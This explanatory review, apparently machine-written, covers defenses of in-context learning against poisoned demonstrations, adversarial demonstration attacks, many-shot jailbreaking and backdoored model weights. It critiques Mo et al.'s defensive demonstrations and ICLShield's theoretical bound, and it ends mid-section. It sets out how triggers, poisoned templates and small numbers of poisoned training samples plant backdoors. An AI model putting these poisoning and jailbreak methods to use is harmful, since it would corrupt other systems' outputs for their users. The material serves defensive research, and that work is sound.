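# Defending in-context learning against manipulated demonstrations

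## In-context learning, manipulated demonstrations and the defender's options

In in-context learning, a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. The prompt is the text the model receives, and the weights are the numbers set during training. Each example, called a demonstration, pairs an input with an answer. The model's own answer depends on the demonstrations, so anyone who can write or alter them has some influence over it. Since 2023, researchers have studied how far that influence goes and how a defender can limit it without changing the weights.

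The name "in-context learning" became common with GPT-3, a model from OpenAI. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) contrasted the method with fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights and typically takes thousands of labeled examples per task. GPT-3 instead used as many demonstrations as fitted into its prompt, usually 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 64.3 percent with an instruction alone, 68.0 with one demonstration and 71.2 with several. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, still describes in-context learning in much the same way, as giving a model a few input-output pairs without changing its parameters.

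A short prompt for sorting film reviews shows the parts:

> Decide whether each review is positive or negative.
>
> The plot went nowhere and the jokes fell flat. → negative
>
> I left the cinema smiling and went back the next day. → positive
>
> Two hours I would like to have back. →

The first line is the instruction, I. The next two are demonstrations, (x_1, y_1) and (x_2, y_2), where x_i is an input and y_i its answer. A prompt can contain any number N of demonstrations. The last line is the query, x, for which the model M predicts an answer, ŷ = M(I; (x_1, y_1); …; (x_N, y_N); x). For a task with fixed labels, ŷ is the label to which M assigns the highest probability; here it should be "negative".

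Researchers still disagree about which part of a demonstration matters most for in-context learning. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) cites one study that found correct labels often matter less than the format and the kind of input, and another that found correct labels can matter a good deal, depending on the model's size and the prompt's design. A defender therefore needs to check more than the labels.

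### Four situations that studies often mix

Results on defenses come from at least four situations, and a method that works in one may lack what it needs in another. The term "poisoning" doesn't reliably distinguish these situations because papers use it differently. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, reserve it for attacks on training or fine-tuning, whereas *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) also applies it to demonstrations, retrieved documents and system prompts. It is safer to distinguish the situations by what the attacker can change and what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes both in its classification of attacks, and an attacker's knowledge may include the defense itself.

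Suppose the film-review prompt comes from a template shared online. An attacker has added a few reviews that all contain the same odd phrase and are all marked positive, whatever they say about the film. The phrase is a trigger, and the added reviews are poisoned demonstrations. The model still answers ordinary queries correctly, but it labels a hostile review positive if the review contains the phrase. *ICLShield* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) names shared templates and agent systems (programs in which a model carries out tasks in several steps) as places where users may not fully control the demonstrations. The attacker controls some of the demonstrations and chooses the trigger, but needs no access to the training data or the weights, so the attack also works on models that a company offers only over the internet. The defender can still trust the weights, the instruction and any examples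 from a separate source, but cannot tell which demonstrations in the template are sound.

An attacker can also leave every label correct and add disruptive text to the inputs. In the film-review prompt, the first review would still carry the label "negative", but with a changed word or a few stray words at the end. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, altered letters and words in the demonstrations while keeping each sentence close to the original. One version of their attack worked on queries that the attacker had not seen. Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2023), in *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, instead added short suffixes to force one fixed answer, such as "positive", whatever the query. Their attack needs no trigger, but it assumes a much stronger attacker, the model's publisher, who can compute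 how each added word shifts the output. In both studies, the attacker changes only the wording of the demonstrations and leaves the labels, instruction, query and weights intact.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training should prevent. In many-shot jailbreaking, the prompt replaces the film reviews with a long run of dangerous requests, each followed by a helpful answer, and the query is one more dangerous request. The attacker is now the user, who writes both the demonstrations and the query, and the right response is a refusal. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, assume that the defender can add to the attacker's text but cannot filter or alter it. The defender can trust the added text and build on the model's safety training, though the attack tries to override that training.

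The attack often works better with more harmful examples, but not in every model. Dai and Patel gave four models up to 128 demonstrations and varied the harmful share. Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B generally complied more often as that share rose, while GPT-OSS-20B rarely complied at any share. Dai and Patel also added ordinary helpful exchanges while keeping the number of harmful demonstrations fixed, which did not always weaken the attack. Compliance fell in Llama and Gemma, did not change significantly in OLMo and rose very slightly in GPT-OSS-20B.

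With a backdoored model, the whole film-review prompt can be clean. The attacker has already planted examples in the training data or interfered with the training itself, so that the model gives a chosen answer when it sees a trigger. *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations* (Mo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) considers a developer who builds a service on a model that a third party may have compromised. The trigger arrives with a query, as a rare word, a fixed sentence, a Biblical style or an unusual sentence structure, although in some of the paper's tests it is in the instruction. The developer cannot trust the weights but can trust the demonstrations, because the developer chooses all of them.

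Planting such a backdoor may take few documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 were enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. The backdoor was a denial of service, in which the trigger made the model's output useless, so the figure may not hold for subtler backdoors.

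The backdoored model and the poisoned template are the easiest of these cases to confuse, because adding clean demonstrations is a proposed defense for both. With a backdoored model, the prompt then contains only clean demonstrations, but with a poisoned template it also contains the attacker's examples. Ren and colleagues argue that earlier defenses of this type, designed for backdoored weights or jailbreaks, do not work well against poisoned templates.

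### Measuring attacks and defenses

Attack success rate is the share of attacked test cases that produce the result the attacker wants, but studies define that result differently. For backdoor attacks on classification tasks, Mo et al. and Ren et al. measure how often the model assigns the attacker's target label to inputs that contain the trigger and have a different true label. Wang et al. measure the share of answers correct with clean demonstrations that become wrong under attack. On a topic-classification test with eight demonstrations, their attack cut LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 77.8 to 1.8 percent, a success rate of 97.7 percent.

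For harmful requests, Zhou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the reply lacks a standard refusal phrase. Chen and colleagues use a second model, LlamaGuard-3, to judge whether the reply is safe. A rambling, useless reply would count as a success under the first rule but might well not under the second.

An attack's measured success rate can vary greatly with how success is defined. In one test by Ren and colleagues, the poisoned demonstrations contained a planted reasoning step that led to a wrong result. On arithmetic problems, the attack success rate against undefended LLaMA-2-7B was 86.3 percent when success meant that the answer included the planted step, but only 8.3 percent when it meant that the answer matched the attacker's final answer.

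Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give two further reasons for caution. One is that the attacks being compared may get different numbers of tries. In a published comparison they examine, one jailbreak was counted as successful if the best-scoring of 392 responses succeeded, while the other had a single response per request. If a single try works 1 percent of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98 percent.

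Errors by the judge also make success rates hard to compare across studies. Let a be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is then TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a). In one example, two systems with the same true rate of 50 percent have measured rates of 60 and 46 percent, although the judge is right 80 percent of the time on both. A drop within one study that keeps the attack, judge and number of tries the same is therefore better evidence than a gap between two studies, though even within one study the judge may err more on one kind of output than on another.

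Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs that nobody has attacked, and it shows how much a defense harms normal performance. It should be read alongside the attack success rate, because a filter that marked every film review as negative would reduce the success rate of an attack towards "positive" to zero but would be useless. Open-ended tasks have no single accuracy, so Fendley and colleagues allow several measures of clean performance. A defense that encourages refusals may also make the model refuse harmless questions, which Chen and colleagues test separately.

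Recovery rate is the share of the lost accuracy that a defense restores:

recovery = (defended accuracy − attacked accuracy) / (clean accuracy − attacked accuracy)

In a sentiment test by Zhou and colleagues, accuracy on negative reviews was 91.6 percent without an attack, 8.2 percent under attack and 41.8 percent under attack with a defence, so recovery was (41.8 − 8.2) / (91.6 − 8.2) = 33.6 / 83.4 = 40.3 percent. These figures cover only negative reviews because the attack pushed answers towards "positive", which raised accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2 to 99.2 percent. Averaging the two classes would have hidden more than half of the drop in accuracy.

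Recovery rates are best read alongside the accuracies they are calculated from. A recovery of 40.3 percent still sounds better than it is, because the defended model got most of the negative reviews wrong and did worse on them than random guessing would. The rate is also unstable when an attack has done little harm. If accuracy has fallen only from 90 to 88 percent, regaining one percentage point counts as 50 percent recovery.

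### What a defense may need

Defenses at the time of use don't change the model's weights, but they require the defender to stand between the user and the model. In the setting of Mo and colleagues, the developer receives the query, modifies it, submits the new version to the model and passes the answer back. The developer doesn't know the trigger or even whether the model has a backdoor, so the defense has to run on innocent queries too, which makes accuracy on clean queries very important.

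Many methods need a pool of clean examples. Mo and colleagues call an example clean if its label is correct, even if its text contains a trigger, because any phrase could be a trigger and nobody can rule them all out. They expect developers to have a small pool already or to be able to make one cheaply, which is plausible for film reviews but much less so for a general assistant. Choosing relevant examples also requires knowing the task, and they concede that the task may not be clear from an open-ended query.

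Some methods need token probabilities, the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next piece of text. A defender can use them to compute perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, and look for words that do not fit. Companies that offer models over the internet may withhold these probabilities, and Chen and colleagues could test a perplexity filter only on models with public weights. A defender can sometimes use another model instead. The method of Ren and colleagues selects clean examples using output probabilities and embeddings (numerical representations of a text's meaning). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o provided neither, so the researchers selected examples with open models and reused them with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

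Defenses also add computation to each query. Mo and colleagues report results with five clean examples per class, which means thirty extra demonstrations with every query to a six-class question classifier. Other methods call a model or a translation service several times for one answer.

### The families of defense

The main options differ in what they do to the prompt:

- Clean demonstrations give the model correctly answered examples of the task, to counter a trigger or an attacker's examples.
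- Refusal demonstrations show a harmful request together with a refusal.
- Demonstrations of attacks with correct labels show a manipulated input together with the answer that it should have received.
- Reordering changes where trusted and untrusted examples stand, because position affects their influence on the answer.
- Filtering looks for suspicious words or examples and deletes them before the model sees the prompt.
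- Rewriting keeps the meaning of a text but changes its wording, for instance by translating it into another language and back, in the hope that the trigger will not survive.
- Voting splits the demonstrations into separate subsets, runs the model once with each and takes the most common answer, so that a few manipulated demonstrations can spoil only a few votes; some versions offer certified robustness, a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the answer.

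Chen and colleagues call defenses that work on the prompt "input-side" and distinguish them from training-time and activation-level defenses. Training-time defenses change the weights, which requires access to the model and additional computing power. Activation-level defenses intervene in the model's internal states while it runs, which a customer who can reach the model only over the internet cannot do.

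## Clean demonstrations for a model with a hidden backdoor

Customers who can reach a model only over the internet can still put examples before each query. Mo and colleagues used this as a defense against backdoored models and coined the term "defensive demonstrations" for the added examples. They released a preprint in 2023 and published the final version in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

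The backdoor here is in the model's weights and every demonstration is clean, so a defense that works in this setting may not work against manipulated demonstrations.

### The procedure

The developer first identifies the task, such as sorting film reviews, and draws labeled examples of it from a clean pool. The model then receives an instruction, the examples and the user's query, in that order. The developer leaves the query unchanged, including any trigger. The developer hopes that after ten or more examples in which the label follows from the content, the model will label the query by its content too.

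Mo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the examples. Random selection draws the same number from each class for every query. Similarity selection uses SimCSE, a sentence-embedding model, to find the examples closest in meaning to the query. The third method, which they call "self-reasoning", uses examples that include reasons for their labels. They took 15 clean examples per class, had ChatGPT explain why each label was right, and drew at random from the results. The name is slightly misleading because ChatGPT writes the reasons in advance, without the backdoored model.

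A demonstration with a reason might look like this:

> The plot went nowhere and the jokes fell flat. → This review is negative because it criticizes both the story and the humor.

### Results on Llama 2

The main tests used Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. Mo and colleagues poisoned 10 percent of its fine-tuning data, well above the 1 percent typical of other studies, to make the test harder. The datasets were SST-2 (film reviews, two classes), Tweet Emotion (four classes) and Trec-coarse (questions, six classes). The table gives attack success rates in percent, with five examples per class in each defended prompt.

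| Dataset | Trigger | No defense | Random | Similar | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Rare word | 99.1 | 17.3 | 29.7 | 10.3 |
| SST-2 | Fixed sentence | 99.0 | 60.0 | 64.1 | 52.9 |
| SST-2 | Biblical style | 69.1 | 38.5 | 42.0 | 27.6 |
| SST-2 | Sentence structure | 100.0 | 55.0 | 61.2 | 40.5 |
| Tweet Emotion | Rare word | 30.6 | 7.7 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| Tweet Emotion | Fixed sentence | 40.2 | 7.2 | 8.7 | 6.3 |
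| Tweet Emotion | Biblical style | 75.7 | 27.4 | 24.9 | 23.3 |
| Tweet Emotion | Sentence structure | 90.9 | 23.8 | 17.8 | 23.1 |
| Trec-coarse | Rare word | 99.2 | 39.5 | 52.6 | 12.0 |
| Trec-coarse | Fixed sentence | 100.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Trec-coarse | Biblical style | 52.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trec-coarse | Sentence structure | 100.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 0.2 |

All three versions helped in all 12 cases, and examples with reasons did best or tied for best in 11. However, the remaining risk varies widely. When the trigger was an unusual sentence structure (the "syntactic" attack), examples with reasons cut the attack's success rate on Trec-coarse from 100 to 0.2 percent, but on SST-2 it was still 40.5 percent. When the trigger was a fixed sentence, the defended model did worse than chance on the attacked film reviews, getting more than half of them wrong.

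Part of the gap between the datasets comes from how attack success is measured. SST-2 has only two labels, so every mistake on an attacked review counts as a success for the attacker. On Trec-coarse, the model can choose any of four wrong labels other than the attacker's target, and the attack then counts as a failure. Mo and colleagues measured attack success and clean accuracy, but not how often the model labeled attacked questions correctly. The 0.2 percent therefore means that the model almost never chose the attacker's label, but it may also have chosen other wrong labels. The measure can't explain the SST-2 result, though, because the same defended model mislabeled only about 3 percent of clean reviews.

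The effect on clean accuracy also depends on the task. In the syntactic test, adding examples with reasons changed clean accuracy from 96.3 to 97.1 percent on SST-2, from 84.9 to 76.9 on Tweet Emotion and from 97.2 to 88.6 on Trec-coarse. On Tweet Emotion, compared with plain random examples, the reasons lowered attack success by a further 1 to 4 percentage points but also lowered clean accuracy by another 3 to 5 points. That looks like a bad trade for a service whose users are nearly all innocent, unless a successful attack would be very harmful.

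The lost accuracy seems to come from a mismatch with the model's training. The backdoored models were trained on each task without demonstrations, but were then given prompts containing up to 30. In a test with the rare-word backdoor, Mo and colleagues also included clean demonstrations in the fine-tuning data, and accuracy on Trec-coarse with five examples per class rose from 90.0 to 97.8 percent. A developer who uses someone else's model can't make this change because they don't control its training. Mo and colleagues also don't report the attack success rate for the model trained this way. A backdoor learned alongside clean demonstrations might be harder to counter with more of them.

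Attack success fell further as Mo and colleagues increased the number of random examples per class from one to five. Over that range, clean accuracy on Trec-coarse fell from 93.4 to 90.0 percent, though they describe clean accuracy as stable.

### Why similar examples do no better

One might expect examples close to the query to be the most useful, but they beat random ones in only four of the 12 cases. On SST-2 they did worse against all four triggers. Mo and colleagues tried four other retrieval tools, and none of them beat random selection there either. (The figures for one tool, Contriever, exactly repeat the undefended rates for three of the four attacks, which looks like a copying error.)

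They don't offer a firm explanation. One possibility is that choosing examples by similarity finds reviews on the same subject, which aren't obviously any better at countering a trigger. For a review that mentioned Sylvester Stallone's career, for example, the method retrieved another review that named him. Random examples may also show more of the variety within each class. The choice of clean examples also had little effect on a backdoored image model. *Context is the Key* (2024) compared 485 clean contexts and found that some made the model slightly more robust but did not prevent the attack.

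### Why reasons may help

Mo and colleagues suggest that reasons show the model how to think about the task correctly. Ge, Li and colleagues (2024) provide some indirect support for this in *When Backdoors Speak*, where they had a backdoored Llama 3 8B explain its own labels for film reviews. GPT-4o rated the coherence of the explanations at 1.9 out of 5 for reviews with a trigger word and 4.1 for clean reviews. With the trigger word present, the backdoored model's attention also shifted away from the review and towards the words it had just generated. If a backdoor works by bypassing the content of the text, demonstrations that tie each label to that content could plausibly weaken it. Ge and colleagues did not test this as a defense.

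The format of the demonstrations makes this explanation less convincing. In the example that Mo and colleagues print, the label comes before the reason, so a model that follows the format chooses its answer before it writes a reason, and writing the reason can't improve that answer. The benefit must come from the reasons in the demonstrations, or perhaps from the change of format, because the attacker presumably trained the backdoor on one-word answers. Demonstrations with full-sentence answers and no reasons would have helped to separate these possibilities, but Mo and colleagues didn't include them in the comparison.

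Mo and colleagues also found that having the model write extra text before its answer can weaken the backdoor attack. They asked a backdoored Llama 3 8B, given no demonstrations, to describe each film review in one sentence before judging it. With a rare word as the trigger, attack success fell from 99.7 to 9.7 percent, compared with 57.4 percent when the model was given random clean examples instead. With the Biblical style as the trigger, the description did slightly worse than the examples, at 35.5 percent compared with 32.0. Asking the model to evaluate its first answer and reconsider beat random examples against four of five triggers. Neither method needs a pool of clean examples, and clean accuracy hardly changed.

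Asking a model to explain or check itself is not dependable, however. In *Chain-of-Scrutiny*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2024) looked for backdoors by comparing a model's reasoning with its answer. Asking for an explanation exposed only about 30 percent of the inputs with a trigger, so they added a carefully written demonstration of step-by-step reasoning. In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026), with an instruction to check each answer for injected preferences, the contamination rate stayed at 75 percent in GPT-4o-mini and rose from 70 to 80 percent in Claude Sonnet 4. Neither study involved a backdoor in the weights, so both are only loosely comparable with the tests on Llama 3.

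### Poisoned instructions and open-ended tasks

Mo and colleagues also tested six triggers placed in the instruction, taken from *Instructions as Backdoors* (2023), on Flan-T5-large, a smaller model from Google. They used only one random example per class, each with a clean instruction. On Trec-coarse, attack success fell below 1 percent for five of the six triggers, but an encoded instruction still succeeded in 33.4 percent of cases, down from 89.8. On SST-2, attack success with the defense ranged from 7.8 to 25.8 percent. Clean accuracy fell by at most about 5 percentage points, less than in the Llama 2 tests.

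Open-ended writing proved harder to protect. Mo and colleagues tested versions of Llama 2 7B with a backdoor that triggered negative answers about either Joe Biden or OpenAI. The demonstrations were neutral answers about a related subject, Donald Trump or DeepMind. Five random demonstrations reduced the share of negative answers about Biden from 48.6 to 38.2 percent, compared with 1.1 percent for a clean model. For OpenAI, the share fell from 80.7 to 55.3 percent, compared with 5.9 percent for a clean model.

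Even these modest gains depended on favorable conditions. A developer who didn't know the attacker's target would have no particular reason to choose Trump or DeepMind for the demonstrations. The neutral answers also came from a clean copy of Llama 2 7B, and a developer who had one could use it instead of the backdoored model.

To test the defense when the developer doesn't know the task, Mo and colleagues built a pool of examples from 28 other tasks and selected from it by similarity to the query and estimated influence on the answer. On film reviews, these examples defended better than random examples of the right task against two of five triggers. Against the rare-word backdoor, they lowered attack success only from 99.7 to 75.6 percent, while clean accuracy dropped from 96.1 to 71.7 percent, which would hardly be acceptable in a general assistant.

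*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor that makes a model reveal its fine-tuning data when it receives a special instruction. The paper argues that demonstrations of the model's ordinary task don't apply as a defense, because the model still performs that task correctly and so they have no errors to correct. It does not test them.

### Evidence from other models

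Clean examples have also helped in a much larger model. *Instructions as Backdoors*, which shares several authors with the work of Mo and colleagues, tested Llama 2 70B with two clean examples per label. In the base model, attack success fell from 96.5 to 48.6 percent on SST-2 and from 84.4 to 33.6 percent on Tweet Emotion. The chat version started from lower rates and ended at 42.2 and 10.4 percent. The result for Llama 3 8B is less encouraging. With a rare-word trigger, clean examples left attack success at 57.4 percent, compared with 17.3 percent in Llama 2 7B.

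The strongest contrary evidence comes from Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*. They designed backdoors to work however a user wrote the prompt. With four clean demonstrations in the prompt, the attack on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, still succeeded in every case on film reviews and question classification, and in 59 percent of cases on news topics. The paper gives no success rates without demonstrations, so the demonstrations may have weakened the attack a little, and four can't cover all six question types. Prompts with the highest clean accuracy also tended to have the highest attack success, so a developer who tunes a prompt for accuracy could strengthen a backdoor without noticing.

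*BadJudge* (2025), which shares an author with Mo and colleagues' paper, comes closest to replicating the version with reasons. The backdoored model was a Mistral 7B trained to grade answers from 1 to 5, and the trigger made it give an answer the top grade. When the attacker had access to the whole training set, five demonstrations with reasons reduced the share of top grades only from 93.8 to 75.0 percent. Agreement with GPT-4o-mini on clean answers, the measure of clean accuracy, fell from 45 to 25 percent. When the attacker could alter only a random part of the data, the share of top grades fell from 25 percent to zero and agreement rose slightly. Averaging the model's weights with another model's reduced the share to zero in both cases, but this requires access to the weights.

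All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and tests of clean demonstrations on newer backdoored models are hard to find. *BadReasoner* (2025) tested a related defense, using instructions instead of demonstrations, on models trained to reason at length. Its backdoor makes a model produce needlessly long reasoning, and prompts asking for efficient reasoning did not stop it. Even at the weakest trigger setting, the output was generally about twice as long as normal.

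## Clean demonstrations beside poisoned ones

When a defender adds clean demonstrations to a poisoned template, the attacker's demonstrations stay in the prompt. Ren and colleagues designed ICLShield for this case and presented it at ICML 2025. They call it the first defense against backdoors planted in the prompt. ICLShield adds a few clean examples from a trusted pool, without trying to find or remove the poisoned ones. It chooses these examples based on a theory of how poisoned demonstrations affect a model. Six examples worked well in the researchers' tests.

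### A task concept and an attack concept

The theory builds on earlier work that treats in-context learning as inference about a hidden "concept". On this view, a model infers the kind of task from the demonstrations and predicts the answer accordingly. Ren and colleagues assume that poisoned demonstrations lead the model to infer two concepts at once. In the film-review template, the task concept, T, would be "label each review by its sentiment", and the attack concept, A, would be "if the review contains the odd phrase, answer positive".

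Let S be all the demonstrations in the prompt, x the query and y a possible answer. The assumption is that the model's prediction is a weighted mixture:

P(y | S, x) = P(y | x, T) × P(T | S, x) + P(y | x, A) × P(A | S, x)

P(T | S, x) and P(A | S, x) are the weights of the two concepts after the model has processed the demonstrations and the query.

The direct evidence for this assumption comes from one small model, OPT-1.3B. When Ren and colleagues replaced the poisoned demonstrations with written instructions describing the task and the attack, the model's output probabilities stayed similar. This result fits the assumption, but a model could produce similar outputs without holding two separate concepts.

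Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) provide better support for the mixture in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. They gave GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B prompts that mixed 20 examples each of three or four tasks, such as naming a country's capital or its continent. The models usually assigned substantial probability to the right answers for at least two of the tasks. The split was uneven, though, and GPT-3.5 was strongly biased toward naming the capital.

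### From the mixture to a bound

Suppose the query contains the trigger. Ren and colleagues assume that T then always gives the correct answer and A always gives the attacker's. The probability that the attack succeeds is then simply the weight of A as a share of both weights:

P(A | S, x) / (P(T | S, x) + P(A | S, x)) = 1 / (r + 1), where r = P(T | S, x) / P(A | S, x)

The ratio r can differ from query to query. A defender wants a figure for the prompt as a whole, so the next step replaces r with R = P(T | S) / P(A | S), the ratio of the weights before any query arrives. The result is the paper's main theorem:

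attack success ≤ 1 / (R + 1)

Bayes' theorem then splits R into three parts. If the prompt has m poisoned and n clean demonstrations, and each is independent of the others once the concept is fixed, then

R = prior × (poisoned factor)^m × (clean factor)^n

The prior is P(T) / P(A), the ratio of the weights on T and A before any demonstrations. The poisoned factor is the probability of a poisoned demonstration's label under T, divided by its probability under A. The clean factor is the same ratio for a clean demonstration. A defender who leaves the attacker's demonstrations in place can't change the prior or the poisoned factor, but can add clean demonstrations or choose ones with a larger clean factor.

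In a hypothetical case, the prior is 1, so both concepts start equal. The prompt contains two poisoned examples that each multiply R by 0.2, and each clean example multiplies it by 1.5.

| Clean examples | R | Bound on attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 1.03 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 2.31 | 0.30 |

With four clean examples, R = 0.2² × 1.5⁴ = 0.20, and the bound is 1 / 1.20 = 0.83. The defender needs eight clean examples to bring the bound just below one half, and about four more for every further poisoned example. The bound depends heavily on the clean factor. If that factor were 1.1 instead of 1.5, ten clean examples would only bring the bound down to 0.91.

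### Problems with the bound

Ren and colleagues get from r to R by averaging r over many queries with the trigger and assuming that the weights of T and A vary independently. If there are only two concepts, this assumption can't hold unless both weights are constant, because they must add up to 1 and so one falls whenever the other rises.

The false assumption does little damage by itself, because one can prove without it that the average of r is at least R. But a high average ratio doesn't guarantee a low rate of attack success. Suppose T has a weight of 0.9 on half of the queries and 0.1 on the other half. The ratios are 9 and 0.11, with an average of about 4.6, which looks safe. But the attack succeeds with probability 0.1 on the first half and 0.9 on the second, or 0.5 on average. The average weights are equal, so R is 1 and the supposed upper bound is also 0.5, but the probability of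 success exceeds it on half of the queries.

Under the paper's other assumptions, 1 / (R + 1) is therefore the average probability of success, and it gives no guarantee for any single query. It also does not directly predict the attack success rate in a classification test, where the model answers with the most probable label. With an average probability of 0.30, the attack success rate can be zero if every query has a probability of 0.30, or nearly 60 percent if that share of queries has a probability just over 0.5 and the rest have zero.

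Even the average depends on queries not shifting the weights of the concepts on balance. This holds for an ideal Bayesian learner if the queries are typical of what it expects. But an attacker puts the trigger in every attacked query, and the trigger itself may raise the weight of A.

Researchers also disagree about whether language models are Bayesian learners. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a closely related condition, the martingale property, which roughly means that a learner's predictions shouldn't drift in a predictable direction as it generates more data for itself. They found violations in three experiments and rejected the Bayesian account. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update beliefs in the prompt. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian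 Inference* (2025) defends the Bayesian view and derives limits on prediction error from it.

Even if the Bayesian picture is roughly right, it is doubtful that the factors multiply. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) modeled how Llama-3.1-8B adopts a persona from up to 128 examples. Like the theory behind ICLShield, their model compares the weights of two concepts, and its predictions correlated with Llama's behavior at 0.98. But each new example counted for less than the one before. In their formula, the total evidence from N examples is multiplied by N^(−α), where α depends on the language model and the task.

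If we apply that discount to the invented numbers, with α = 0.5 for illustration, four clean examples give 0.66 instead of 0.83, and ten give 0.44 instead of 0.30. The defender still needs eight to get below one half, but examples beyond that now help much less. This is an extrapolation, because the persona prompts contained no examples that pointed in opposite directions.

### Why would an example without the trigger help?

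A more basic objection is that the clean factor can be exactly 1. A perfect backdoor gives the correct answer whenever the trigger is absent, so an ordinary review with the correct label fits A exactly as well as it fits T. Since 1^n is always 1, no number of such examples would change R. Ren and colleagues infer only that the factor is at least 1, which allows for this case, and they define the attacker's goal to include correct answers when there is no trigger.

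Perfect concepts also cause problems for the poisoned factor. If a poisoned demonstration has a wrong label, a task concept that is always right gives that label a probability of zero. One such example would make R zero, and no number of clean examples could raise it. The classification attack used in the ICLShield tests, which comes from *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024), instead keeps the labels correct and puts the trigger only into examples that belong to the target class. Those examples fit both concepts perfectly, so their factor is also 1, and R equals the prior whatever the prompt contains. The theory can explain the measured results only if at least one of the concepts is imperfect.

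One test gives good evidence that a model can learn the attack concept imperfectly. The backdoor was meant to make GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small open model, refuse requests containing the trigger. The model refused 90.5 percent of those requests, but also 71.5 percent of requests without the trigger. It had apparently learned something close to "refuse", and an ordinary helpful answer does count as evidence against that. ICLShield reduced the two rates to 24.0 and 5.0 percent.

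But the same explanation doesn't work well for film reviews. With the poisoned prompt, LLaMA-2-7B labeled 92.6 percent of clean reviews correctly, and the attack succeeded on 93.3 percent of the reviews it targeted. Although this backdoor was close to perfect, ICLShield cut attack success to 33.1 percent.

Clean examples may help simply by changing the balance of labels. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) describes two well-known biases in which models tend to favor the most frequent label in the demonstrations and the labels near the end. If most demonstrations in a template are labeled positive, adding negative ones could make "positive" less likely for any query, with or without a trigger. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) likewise describes the bias toward the most frequent label as a shift in how probable each label is to begin with. The *Salamandra Technical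 Report* (2025), which measured this bias with four film reviews per prompt, found it weaker in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. Many of the models in the ICLShield tests are neither large nor trained in that way. Ren and colleagues varied the choice and number of clean examples but didn't test whether the benefit remains when the label balance stays fixed.

Models may also do something closer to counting examples than to multiplying probabilities. Xiong and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on one task at a time, then gave it prompts that mixed two tasks. The probability of each task's answer roughly matched that task's share of the examples. Such a model might count an ordinary review towards the task even though the review is also consistent with the backdoor. Clean examples would then dilute a perfect backdoor too, though not for a Bayesian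 reason.

### The opposite effect in fine-tuning

Clean examples without a trigger can also make a backdoor stronger. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed this for fine-tuning. The researchers instructed one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written without the German instruction, for users with other names or none, the trained model answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never when it mentioned another name.

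Their explanation is that the task and the trigger always occur together in the poisoned data, so the model can attribute the behavior to the task. Clean examples of the same task rule that out and leave the trigger as the explanation. A simple regression model gives the strength of the resulting backdoor as

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

The numbers of poisoned and clean examples are n_p and n_c. The variable q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists linking the behavior to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative constants a = 50 and c = 1,500, and q = 1, adding 100,000 clean examples to 5,000 poisoned ones raises L from 0.03 to 0.76. More clean examples always help the attacker under this formula, but never under the theory of Ren and colleagues.

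The effect was strongest when the clean data closely matched the poisoned data in task and format, and ICLShield adds examples of this kind. But attack success fell in every ICLShield test, so the effect doesn't seem to carry over to prompts of this kind. One reason may be that the prompts were designed to include clean examples, which would already have provided the contrast. Fine-tuning results are also mixed. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that in tests on GPT-3.5-turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples brought attack success above 80 percent, and a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference.

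### How ICLShield chooses its examples

ICLShield picks half of its clean examples by similarity and half by confidence. Both rules are meant to raise the clean factor, P(y | x, T) / P(y | x, A), where y is now the example's correct label.

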